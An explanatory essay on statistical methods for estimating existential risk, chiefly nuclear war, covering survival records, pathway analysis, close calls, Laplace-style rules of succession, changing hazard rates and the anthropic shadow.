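# Estimating existential risk from technology: survival records, pathway models and close calls

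## What is being estimated, and two ways to estimate it

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills every human being or permanently destroys humanity's potential, as an irreversible collapse of civilisation would. Existential risk is the probability of such an event over a stated period. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and, on some views, artificial intelligence might be able to cause one. Researchers usually estimate a probability by counting how often an event has happened, but no technology has yet caused an existential catastrophe, so the probability has to be inferred.

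Nuclear war shows how hard it is to estimate such a risk. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, about 81 years by the end of 2026. People who study that history give very different estimates. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, puts the risk of a major nuclear war at around 1 percent a year (Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, 2021). Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* gives 1.1 percent a year for nuclear war of any kind. In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and their answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent (Scouras, *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, 2021).

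Plain ignorance explains some of this spread. But people also use different evidence, and quite often they are answering different questions.

### Two kinds of evidence

A base-rate model estimates a probability from the number of times an event has happened and the number of years or cases in which it could have happened. If the event has never happened, the result is called a zero-event estimate. For nuclear war, the evidence is a survival record, the period in which the catastrophe could have happened and did not. If the chance of war were 10 percent every year, a run of 81 years without war would occur about once in 5,000 tries. At 1 percent it would occur 44 percent of the time, and at 0.01 percent nearly always. The record is therefore strong evidence against 10 percent but only weakly separates the two lower figures.

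In pathway analysis, the researcher writes down the chains of events that could lead to the catastrophe and gives each step a rate or a probability. Multiplying these figures along a chain gives the probability of the whole chain, provided each figure is the chance of that step once the earlier ones have happened.

Hellman explains the difference with Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Until July 2000 it had no fatal crash, and on a base-rate view it looked safer than any other airliner. Because it had made so few flights, a single crash then made it statistically the most dangerous. That crash had four steps: a tyre burst on runway debris, the tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. The first two steps had happened before. Concorde's tyres failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of subsonic airliners, and more than a tenth of those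 failures had pierced a tank. For the other two steps, an analyst could have used fire and crash data from other aircraft. Hellman thinks such an analysis might have grounded the fleet, but he has the benefit of hindsight. Concorde also had wing cracks, had lost pieces of rudder in flight and had a long list of engine problems, and before the crash nobody knew which of these problems would matter.

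A close call is an event that completes some steps of a pathway to catastrophe and then stops, such as a burst tyre that pierces a tank without starting a fire. Close calls are the main evidence that pathway analysis adds to the record of whether catastrophes occurred. Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss. Every toss so far has landed on tails, meaning deterrence held, and a base-rate analyst records only those results. Hellman also asks whether the coin teetered on its edge before landing, as he believes it did in 1962 during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

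Beard, Rowe and Fox make the same point with asteroids in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020). Suppose asteroids of a certain size strike the Earth at a rate of 0.004 a year. There is a 67 percent chance that a century of observation would contain no strike, and the record alone would then make the danger look smaller than it is. Counting the asteroids that passed close by would help correct the error.

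Pathway analysis cannot guarantee that its list of chains is complete, and a chain that nobody thought of counts as zero in the total. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (National Academies, 2023) recommends that analysts include every class of scenario they can envision, so as not to underestimate the risk. A survival record has no such gap, because a record of 81 years without a nuclear war covers every possible cause, including those nobody has imagined.

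Both methods depend on a reference class, the set of past cases that the analyst treats as similar enough to the present one to supply a frequency. For a fuel fire on Concorde, the class might be subsonic airliners or supersonic military jets, which could give different answers. For nuclear war, the analyst first has to choose a starting date. Hellman counts from 1955, when both superpowers had large arsenals, which gave him 66 years at the time of writing. Counting from 1945 and including the bombing of Japan gives one nuclear war in about 81 years, or 1.2 percent a year, while counting only nuclear wars between nuclear-armed states gives zero.

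Often the analyst also has an opinion before looking at the evidence. Her prior is the set of probabilities she gives to the possible answers beforehand, and her posterior is the set she gives them after taking the evidence into account. Suppose she thinks the annual risk of nuclear war is either 0.1 percent or 1 percent, and gives each a prior of one half. The chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war is 92 percent at the lower risk and 44 percent at the higher one. After 81 years without one, her posterior for the higher risk is 0.44 divided by the sum of 0.44 and 0.92, so it has fallen only from a half to about a third. Beard and colleagues point out that when evidence is this thin, the prior matters much more than it does in most of science.

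### From an annual rate to a century

A hazard rate is the expected number of events per year. When the rate is small, it nearly equals the annual probability of at least one event. For example, a rate of 0.01 corresponds to a probability of 0.995 percent. The difference is larger at high rates, and a rate of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of 18 percent.

To get from a year to a century, start with survival. If the chance of war is *p* each year, the chance of escaping it for *t* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *t* times. Cut the years into ever finer slices and this becomes e^(−μt), where μ is the hazard rate and e is about 2.718. The probability of at least one event is the remainder:

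P = 1 − e^(−μt)

At 1 percent a year over 100 years, μt equals 1 and P is 63 percent. Adding 1 percent a hundred times gives 100 percent, which is the average number of wars per century (one) rather than the chance of at least one. Some centuries would have two or three wars, and 37 percent would have none. For nuclear war, only the chance of at least one makes much sense, because a first nuclear attack and the reaction to it would change the odds of another, as Scouras notes.

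| Annual rate | 10 years | 85 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 57% | 63% |
| 3% | 26% | 92% | 95% |

The 85-year column uses Hellman's figure for the life expectancy of a child born today. He argues that even a crude estimate is worth having, because a risk of one in 100 million a year would be tolerable, while at 1 percent a year a nuclear war within the child's lifetime is more likely than not. His friend Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, disagrees about the need for numbers. In *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), Cerf writes that people can twist quantitative estimates to support whatever they like, and that any positive risk of a global nuclear exchange is unacceptable. His second point may be reason enough to want the risk lower, but it doesn't help someone choose between reducing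 this risk and reducing another.

The formula can also be solved for the annual rate, μ = −ln(1 − P)/t. The average answer in the Lugar survey was 29 percent over ten years, which is 3.4 percent a year. That rate is well above Hellman's, although 29 percent looks modest next to his lifetime odds.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) shows that the same expression holds for a changing rate if μ stands for its average over the period. This matters for nuclear war because the danger comes in bursts. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of the total risk over the 66 years he considers. Because nobody can predict when the next such month will come, he uses a constant rate for the future.

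When the rate is uncertain, using its average overstates the chance of war over a long period. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 percent a year. The chance of war within a century is 9.5 percent at the lower rate and 85 percent at the higher one, which average to 47 percent. Using the average rate of 1 percent would give 63 percent. The estimates differ because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, so the chance of war over a century rises more slowly as the rate increases.

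### Fixing the question

An estimate has to specify which event it covers. A single nuclear detonation, a nuclear war, a nuclear war that kills a billion people and one that kills everyone are progressively less likely, because each is a special case of the one before. Scouras uses the broadest category, "nuclear weapon use", which he defines as any detonation other than a test, deliberate or accidental, anywhere in the world. He chooses it because any use could draw in the major nuclear powers. Hellman uses "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" interchangeably, while granting that a nuclear war could stay limited. This simplifies the exposition but leaves some doubt about what his 1 percent covers. The choice of event makes a real difference to the estimate. Rethink Priorities puts the probability of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38 percent a year, about a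 third of its figure for nuclear war in general.

An estimate also needs a period. Hellman refuses to speak of "the probability of a nuclear war" without one because, he argues, the phrase has no meaning. The estimates that Scouras collects show why he is right. John F. Kennedy's "between one out of three and even" was for war, not explicitly nuclear war, in a single crisis. The physicist Richard Garwin's 10 to 20 percent was for a terrorist bomb in an American or European city in one year. The political scientist John Mueller gave less than one in a million for each terrorist attempt. To compare Mueller's figure with Garwin's, one must also know how many attempts to expect in a year.

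A risk estimate may forecast either what will happen or what would happen if current policy continued. Beard and colleagues generally read estimates as "business as usual" figures, which assume that people go on reducing the risk about as much as they did when the estimate was made. They suspect that this usually overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better government, though they allow that economic development can also make global systems more fragile. An alarming estimate may also turn out wrong because it prompts people to act. Hellman offers his figure for the coming year and thinks it reasonable to extend it over the next several decades. Any century figure calculated from the formula should carry the same business-as-usual condition.

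Two estimates of nuclear risk can seem to conflict when they are about different events. Suppose one writer gives nuclear war a 1 percent chance each year, and hence 63 percent over a century, while another puts the risk from nuclear war at 0.01 percent over the same century. The figures differ by a factor of more than 6,000, but they are compatible if the second is the chance that a nuclear war happens and leads to existential catastrophe. The *Nuclear weapons problem profile*, an overview for people considering work on the problem, gives both kinds of figure. It puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years at 20 to 50 percent, and the existential risk from nuclear war over the same period at around 0.01 percent. Together, these figures imply that the chance of a nuclear war leading to existential catastrophe is somewhere between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000.

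Similarly, Scouras (2019) says in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that nuclear war could kill billions and set civilisation back by centuries, but is not an existential risk, because he sees no credible scenario in which humanity fails to survive and repopulate the Earth. This view is compatible with Hellman's 1 percent. Researchers do disagree about how often a nuclear war would end in extinction or permanent collapse. According to the *Profile*, published estimates of existential risk from nuclear war range from 0.005 to 1 percent over a century, a factor of 200.

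The word "existential" adds to the confusion because writers define it differently. Scouras, writing about the Cold War, calls the Soviet Union an existential threat, by which he means a threat to the United States as a constitutional republic. Beard and colleagues extend the term to any major catastrophe that people commonly associate with extinction or collapse. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replies to them that the probability depends on how severe an event must be to count, so an analyst must set that threshold first.

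### Natural and technological records

Humanity has faced asteroids, volcanic eruptions and natural disease throughout its existence, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take to be at least 200,000 years. It has faced nuclear weapons for one lifetime. The natural record is about 2,500 times as long, so it supports much stronger conclusions about risk. If the risk of extinction were 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about 1 in 10⁸⁷. From survival alone, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual probability of extinction from all natural causes together is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

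Besides having a long record, natural hazards have left traces that researchers can count separately, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use these as a check. Asteroids at least a kilometre across hit Earth about once in 500,000 years, and those at least five kilometres across about once in 6 million. Other species have faced these hazards too, and fossils give a rough idea of how often mammal species go extinct. There is no such outside check for nuclear war, because no other species has built nuclear weapons.

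Technological risk also changes with what people do. The risk of nuclear war, unlike the rate of asteroid impacts, depends on who governs, the size of arsenals, alliances and the number of states with nuclear weapons. The natural bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Human survival before 1945 provides no evidence about the risk of nuclear war, because nuclear war was not yet possible.

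Some risks fall between the two kinds. Modern travel can spread a natural disease much further than it would once have gone, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The old survival record still helps in judging claims about these risks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who thinks natural disease now carries a risk of extinction above 1 in 1,000 a year must also believe that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk by more than 14.

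They then argue that technological risks are probably larger than natural ones, using the Cuban missile crisis as an illustration. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, Kennedy's odds of 1 in 3 or higher would put the risk of extinction in 1962 at 1 in 3,000 or higher, more than four times their ceiling for natural causes. The one in a thousand is an assumption, and the result also depends on whose odds of war are used. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the chance of nuclear war in that crisis at up to 1 in 100. His figure gives an extinction risk of at most 1 in 100,000, well under the ceiling.

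## Estimating the risk from the record of survival

Analysts can use a survival record to test any proposed hazard rate. They calculate how likely a record of that length would have been if the rate were correct, and give less credence to rates that would have made it very unlikely.

The previous section used e^(−μt), the chance of surviving *t* years at a hazard rate of μ, to look ahead with the rate fixed. This section instead fixes *t* at the length of the survival record and varies μ. Statisticians then call the expression the likelihood of μ, which is the probability of the record given the rate. Calculating the probability of the rate given the record also requires a prior for μ.

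### Two hundred thousand years of natural risk

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare each possible rate of natural extinction with a baseline of 1 in 100 million a year, at which humanity would almost certainly have survived 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, that survival is a tenth as likely as at the baseline, and at 1 in 14,000 it is a millionth as likely. They therefore treat rates above 1 in 87,000 as unlikely and rates above 1 in 14,000 as almost impossible. A longer record lowers both limits in proportion, so they depend on which fossils mark the beginning of humanity. The last row of the table applies the same two thresholds, a tenth and a millionth, to the years since the bombing of Nagasaki.

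| Record | Length in years | Higher annual rates are unlikely | Higher annual rates are almost impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, from Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, from Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Since the split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
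| No nuclear war | 81 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 6 |

*Homo erectus* and other *Homo* species died out during those two million years, but the genus survived. The row for the genus therefore bounds the risk of losing the whole lineage, which is a rarer event than losing one species.

Other species provide a check on these limits. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median hominin species spans 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossils. For mammals, the highest fossil-based estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a risk of about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. All of these figures imply an annual extinction risk well below the upper limit of 1 in 14,000. They are also less affected by the selection effect that arises because humans can only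 look back on a past they survived.

One estimate is that volcanic eruptions ejecting more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen every 17,000 years. That is about five times as often as the 1 in 87,000 limit would allow if each of them caused extinction, so evidently not all of them do. The largest eruption of the past two million years came 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that human communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. The far larger outpourings of lava that geologists link to mass extinctions happen once every 20 to 30 million years.

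The mammal figures also show how far an upper bound can lie above a realistic estimate. If humans faced the same natural risk as a typical mammal, even the highest mammal estimate would put the true rate nearly 40 times below the upper bound of 1 in 14,000.

None of this covers nuclear weapons, whose record starts only in 1945.

### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

Analysts often report a 95 percent upper bound, the annual rate at which there would have been only a 5 percent chance of seeing no events. For 81 years without a nuclear war, solving e^(−81μ) = 0.05 gives μ = 3.0/81, or 3.7 percent a year. For any record with no events, the bound is about three divided by the number of years.

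This bound is an upper limit on the annual risk, though it is easily mistaken for an estimate. At 3.7 percent a year, the chance of a nuclear war within a century would be 97.5 percent. But the record contains no nuclear war, so every lower rate fits it better, and zero fits best. The bound also falls slowly. It would take 300 years without a nuclear war to bring it down to 1 percent, and 30,000 to bring it down to 1 in 10,000. A high bound therefore reflects the shortness of the record as much as the danger.

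Zero is not a useful estimate either, since people could start a nuclear war tomorrow. An analyst has to combine the likelihood with a prior to get a figure between zero and the upper bound.

### Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior

Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, proposed the best-known way of doing this. Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, the analyst regards every annual probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. This is a uniform prior. After *S* events in *T* trials, her probability for an event in the next trial is

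(S + 1)/(T + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to the data. With no wars in 81 years, the rule gives a 1/83, or 1.2 percent, chance of war next year.

Arbital's online explanation, *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, uses billiard balls to show where such figures come from. In a version for nuclear war, we roll one ball along a table and mark where it stops. We then roll a ball for each year, and count a war in that year if its ball stops left of the mark. The mark is equally likely to be anywhere on the table, which corresponds to the uniform prior. After 81 years without a war, the first ball is the leftmost of 82. Next year brings a war only if the new ball stops left of all the others. Each of the 83 balls is equally likely to end up leftmost, so the chance is 1 in 83.

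The same picture gives the risk over the next century. For 100 more years to pass without nuclear war, the first ball must be the leftmost of 182. Before any other balls were thrown, the chance of that was 1 in 182, and the chance that it would be the leftmost of the first 82 was 1 in 82. Since it is already known to be the leftmost of the first 82, the chance that it stays leftmost is 1/182 divided by 1/82, or 45 percent. The chance of at least one nuclear war is therefore 55 percent.

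Compounding the 1.2 percent annual risk over 100 years would have given 70 percent. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* criticises this kind of extrapolation because it treats a forecast for one year as if it were the known bias of a coin. Someone who is unsure of the annual rate will lower their estimate with each year that passes without war. After another century without war, Laplace's rule would give only 1/183, or 0.5 percent, for the following year. The 55 percent estimate for the century already allows for this revision.

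The uniform prior has an awkward feature. An analyst who spreads her belief evenly over probabilities has not spread it evenly over odds, or over the logarithm of the odds, so the meaning of "no opinion" depends on the scale she happens to use. As *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains, the prior named after the British scientist Harold Jeffreys is meant to give the same result on every scale. For a yes-or-no event its density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and near 1. The rule then becomes

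(S + ½)/(T + 1)

For nuclear war, this gives a 0.5/82, or 0.6 percent, chance next year, half of Laplace's figure. The chance of a century without nuclear war is about 67 percent, close to the square root of Laplace's 45 percent, so the chance of war in that century is about 33 percent.

Laplace's rule also gives different answers for different units of time. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a one in three chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48 percent. To avoid this problem, Sevilla and Erdil propose that after *T* years without an event, the chance of getting through another *t* years without one is 1/(1 + t/T). For nuclear war, this formula again gives 1.2 percent for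 next year and 55 percent for the next 100 years, because with 81 yearly trials the choice of unit makes little difference. It also gives even odds of another 81 years without war.

### How much the prior decides

Both rules start from the odd assumption that, before there is any evidence, the event has a 50 percent chance of happening in the first year. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects that this would have meant a 50 percent chance of nuclear war in 1950, the first year after two countries had the bomb. The same rule would have given the Gherkin, a London office tower, a 50 percent chance of collapsing in its first year. The rule leaves out the good reasons people had to reject both figures.

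To fix this, the essay replaces 1/(N + 2) with 1/(N + M + 2), where *N* is the number of years without the event and *M* is chosen to match the risk that seemed reasonable at the start. For nuclear war, *M* might come from how often the two most powerful states have historically begun an all-out war with each other. An *M* of 50 means a first-year risk of about 2 percent. The table gives the estimates after 81 years without a nuclear war under five starting opinions.

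| Starting opinion | First year | Next year | Next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 50% | 1.2% | 55% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 0.6% | 33% |
| *M* = 50 | 2% | 0.75% | 43% |
| *M* = 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.09% | 8.5% |
| Half on "impossible", half on Laplace | 25% | 0.015% | 0.7% |

The evidence is the same in every row, but the estimates for the century range from under 1 percent to 55 percent. Surviving 81 years is almost equally likely under any of the low rates, so the record barely changes an analyst's relative confidence in them.

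The last row needs some explanation. Laplace's prior gives no weight to the possibility that the risk is exactly zero, so it makes the event certain over a long enough future. Laplace applied his rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and put the odds on the next one at about 1.8 million to 1. Arbital comments that even in his day, Laplace might have singled out "the sun always rises" as an especially likely hypothesis. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative rule, and *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, 2023) finds the predictions of the adjusted rules closer to common sense. If half the prior goes to a risk of zero and half to Laplace's uniform spread, 81 years without the event raise the probability that it is impossible from 1/2 to 82/83.

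This prior is silly for nuclear war, which nobody seriously thinks is impossible, but reasonable for human extinction through nuclear war. Scouras sees no credible route from nuclear war to extinction and would presumably go further.

The weakness of these rules is clearest when they are applied to extinction. In the 81 years since 1945, there has been neither a nuclear war nor human extinction. Laplace's rule therefore gives extinction through nuclear war the same probability as nuclear war itself, 1.2 percent for next year and 55 percent for the century. Both answers can be right only if every nuclear war kills everyone. The rule uses only the number of events and the number of trials, so it cannot account for one event being a special case of the other.

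Splitting up the event causes a similar problem. Nine states have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 possible pairs of opponents. If each pair is generously credited with an 81-year record of not fighting a nuclear war, Laplace's rule gives each a risk of 1.2 percent a year. If the pairs were independent, the chance of a nuclear war somewhere would then be 35 percent a year, whereas applying the rule once to the whole world gives 1.2 percent.

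Sevilla and Erdil similarly warn that their own formula does badly when the record is still short and there is reason to expect a long wait. Existential catastrophe from a recent technology is such a case, at least for anyone who thinks the risk is low.

### Years, crises and pairs of states

The choice of starting year has only a small effect on the estimate. Laplace's rule gives 1.2 percent counting from 1945. It gives 1.3 percent over the 77 years since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and a nuclear war between two nuclear states became possible, and 1.4 percent over the 71 years since 1955, Hellman's starting date. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting when the probability of the event rose sharply and, where no date stands out, averaging over several.

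Counting the bombing of Japan in a record that starts in 1945 inflates the estimated risk. With one event in 81 years, Laplace's rule gives 2/83, or 2.4 percent, twice the figure for a record with no events. An analyst who starts the record at the first event is certain to find an event in it, so that event provides no evidence about the rate. Sevilla and Erdil's version leaves it out, which brings the estimate back to 1.2 percent.

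Counting crises instead of years changes the estimate more. Most years since 1945 contained little that could have started a nuclear war, so treating the period as 81 separate tests may be misleading. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, counts three occasions on which nuclear war was a credible prospect: the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the Kargil War between India and Pakistan in 1999. Three trials are too few to rule out a high risk per crisis. If each crisis had a 10 percent chance of becoming a nuclear war, there would be a 73 percent chance that all three ended without one. If each had a 20 percent chance, that figure would still be 51 percent. The 95 percent upper bound on the risk is 63 percent per crisis.

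Steward counts three crises in roughly 60 years, or one every 20 years. If a fifth of them led to nuclear war, the world would have one such war per century on average. He concludes that the historical data cannot meaningfully distinguish one nuclear war in 100 years from one in 10,000. The likelihoods support his conclusion, since 81 years without nuclear war are only about 2.2 times as probable at the lower rate as at the higher.

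By coincidence, Laplace's rule applied to three crises that passed without nuclear war also gives a one in five chance of nuclear war in the next. At three crises in 81 years, that comes to 0.7 percent a year, close to the estimates from counting years. This agreement is only weakly reassuring, because the crisis-based estimate depends on a prior that gave the first crisis an even chance of nuclear war, and on Steward's list of crises, which other analysts could lengthen or shorten. The estimate also leaves out any nuclear war that begins without a crisis.

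Political scientists have tried to get around the small sample by counting each pair of states in each year as a separate case. This gives them thousands of cases but adds little evidence about nuclear states, because there are so few of them. Steward reviews two such studies, both about war of any kind. Robert Rauchhaus concluded that pairs without nuclear weapons were between 893,000 and 8.5 million times as likely to go to war as pairs in which both sides had them. Steward finds this unconvincing, partly because many of the pairs had no reason to fight and partly because the method does not work when an outcome never occurs in the data. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller used a sounder method and got a much less precise estimate. If they leave out the Kargil War, pairs without nuclear weapons are 1.6 times as likely to go to war, with a 95 percent range from 0.09 to 30. If they include it,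 the figure drops to 0.47. Whether Kargil counts as a war depends on a difference of about 100 battlefield deaths.

### The argument from harmless technologies

An analyst could count inventions instead of years or crises. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt argues that technology as such cannot raise the risk far above its historical level, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe. He defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade. The events that killed that many people since 1500 were wars, famines and epidemics, which occurred at a rate of about 2 percent a year.

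The argument is an ordinary zero-event estimate, shown here with invented numbers. Suppose people have introduced 1,000 major technologies since 1500 and none has caused such a catastrophe. The 95 percent upper bound on the risk is then 0.3 percent per technology. At about two new technologies a year, that adds at most 0.6 percent a year to the historical 2 percent. Someone who thinks a new invention is dangerous merely because it is new and powerful has to explain this record.

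Part of the record depends on how Steinhardt assigns causes. He lists the world wars under war, although industrial weapons made much of the killing possible. Bostrom (2019) points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the European inventions that enabled ocean travel and distant conquest were catastrophic for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. Steinhardt's claim is easier to defend if it is narrowed to the claim that no technology has directly caused a worldwide catastrophe the way a plague has.

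The more serious objection is that the reference class includes mostly inventions that could not have killed 1 percent of humanity under any circumstances. Counting the zip fastener as a trial that humanity survived is like adding the years before 1945 to the record for nuclear war. If only five of the thousand technologies could have caused a catastrophe, the upper bound is 45 percent for each, and Laplace's rule gives 1 in 7 for the sixth. Those five trials are also not over. Nuclear weapons have not yet caused a catastrophe on this definition, but they remain in service and still could.

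Bostrom illustrates the objection by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity can't put a ball back, because it can't un-invent things. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

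Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Any capable student could then have destroyed a city, and governments would have had to ban glass or lose their cities. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not have known whether a bomb would be easy or hard to make. The difficulty came from the physics of the bomb, so it gives no assurance that the next discovery in another field will be as hard to turn into a weapon.

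This is a good answer to anyone who takes the past thousand inventions as proof that the next is safe. It doesn't show that the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom leaves that question open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. His remark about luck also goes beyond the record, because a run of harmless draws could come from good luck or from an urn with few or no black balls. He acknowledges that some prominent scholars of international security, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the probability of nuclear war has always been very low.

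The urn model supports a high estimate of risk only if dangerous technologies make up a growing share of new ones. There is some reason to think they do, since no invention before 1945 could have destroyed a city in a moment, while current biology may give small groups the means to kill on a vast scale. But a commenter in the forum discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* replies that a new technology can also make future ones less dangerous. The commenter gives the example of medicine, whose advances over the past century have lowered the risk of a human-caused pandemic.

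Steinhardt accepts much of the objection. He recommends looking for new technologies that share features with past causes of catastrophe, such as the ability to replicate or to coordinate in pursuit of power, and singles out engineered pathogens, some kinds of nanotechnology, nuclear weapons and AI. He personally expects AI to add ten percentage points over 25 years to a base rate of 5 percent for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. So even he treats the record of harmless inventions as a starting point that a specific argument can change substantially.

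### When the hazard changes

All the figures so far assume a constant rate. If the rate varied, a record with no events limits only its average over the period, not how it changed, and today's rate may be far from that average. For 81 years without nuclear war, the yearly rates can add up to at most 3.0 at the 95 percent level, however they were distributed. If the rate was constant, today's rate is at most 3.7 percent. If it rose in a straight line from zero in 1945, today's rate could be as high as 7.4 percent. If it doubled every ten years, it could be as high as 21 percent now, and if it halved every ten years, it is at most 0.08 percent.

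The long natural record is even less sensitive to recent change. If the risk of extinction had jumped a thousandfold in 1945, the average over 200,000 years would have risen by only about 40 percent, well within the margin of error of any fossil estimate.

If almost all the risk since 1945 fell in a few weeks during a few crises, the quiet years provide hardly any evidence about how crises end. The effective sample is then closer to Steward's three than to 81, and a forecast for the next century depends mainly on how many crises that century will contain.

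It may also be wrong to measure risk per year, because, as Steinhardt suggests, risk might follow population, economic output or technical progress instead. World output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the 1,900 years before, so if catastrophes kept pace with those doublings, they would now be much more frequent than in the past. Steinhardt does not see this in the data. Major famines have become rarer since about 1960, probably because food production and storage have improved. The largest wars have also become rarer, which he attributes to a period of American dominance that may be ending. If he is right about the causes, there is some reason to expect fewer famines in future, but the decline in war could reverse within a few years.

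## Correcting for the fact that only survivors can look back

People who look back will find no human extinction in their past, however high the risk was. If a catastrophe had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would be alive to study the record. The previous section treated 200,000 years of human survival as strong evidence that natural risks are low. Some researchers object that, for this reason, it may be weak evidence or none.

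Researchers disagree about whether to correct for the selection effect mentioned earlier. The dispute matters most for events that nobody would survive, and much less for nuclear war, which many people would probably live through.

### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates based on observed frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that destroy observers. The "shadow" is the set of histories that leave nobody alive to look back on them. The argument uses a toy model that Ćirković had worked out in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

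Suppose a giant volcanic eruption has probability *P* of happening in a given period, and humanity survives an eruption with probability *Q*. Take 1,000 planets with *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1. The eruption strikes 500 of them and leaves survivors on 50. Another 500 planets had no eruption, so 550 still have inhabitants, and only 50 of those, or 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. In general, the share of survivors who find one is

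PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

The true probability of 50 percent is 5.5 times the survivors' estimate. For rare events this ratio approaches 1/*Q*, which would be 10 in this example, and it grows without limit as *Q* falls towards zero. Ćirković concludes that the past is no guide at all to events that humanity could not survive.

### How long observers take to appear

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked whether this effect could undermine their limits on the rate of natural extinction. They assumed that early humans had to reach some stage, such as language, writing or science, before anyone could study the human past. They recalculated the likelihood of each extinction rate, considering only histories in which humanity reached that stage. The result depends on how long humanity takes to reach it, so they tried four models of the timing.

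In the simplest model, observers appear through a single chance event that is equally likely in any year, such as a mutation that makes language possible. The correction is largest when this event is extremely rare, which changes the likelihood of an extinction rate μ from e^(−μt) to (1 + μt)e^(−μt). Even then, the limit above which an extinction rate is almost impossible to reconcile with the record rises only from 1 in 14,000 a year to 1 in 12,000, and the weaker limit rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 50,000.

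The correction is small because a high extinction rate leaves little time for observers to appear. Suppose species like ours typically die out after 1,000 years, while observers take a million years on average to appear. Nearly all such species die out before producing observers. The few exceptions produce them unusually early, after about 1,000 years, so those observers find a short survival record. A 200,000-year record would still be very surprising.

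Two other models make early observers less likely. In one, the chance of reaching the stage grows over time, perhaps because the population becomes denser. In the other, several chance steps have to happen in order. With two steps of a million years each and the same extinction rate, survivors would still have a record of only about 2,000 years. The bias becomes severe only under extreme assumptions. For a 200,000-year record to be typical at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of reaching the stage would have to grow as the 13th power of time, or the second model would need 16 steps. Either assumption puts the chance of observers within the first 10,000 years below one in a trillion.

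In the last model, observers always appear after exactly τ years. Every species that produces observers has therefore survived at least that long, so only the years after τ carry information about the risk. The likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t − τ)). If τ is the full 200,000 years, the likelihood equals 1 for every rate, and the record provides no evidence for favoring a risk of 1 in 100 a year over one of 1 in 100 million, or the reverse.

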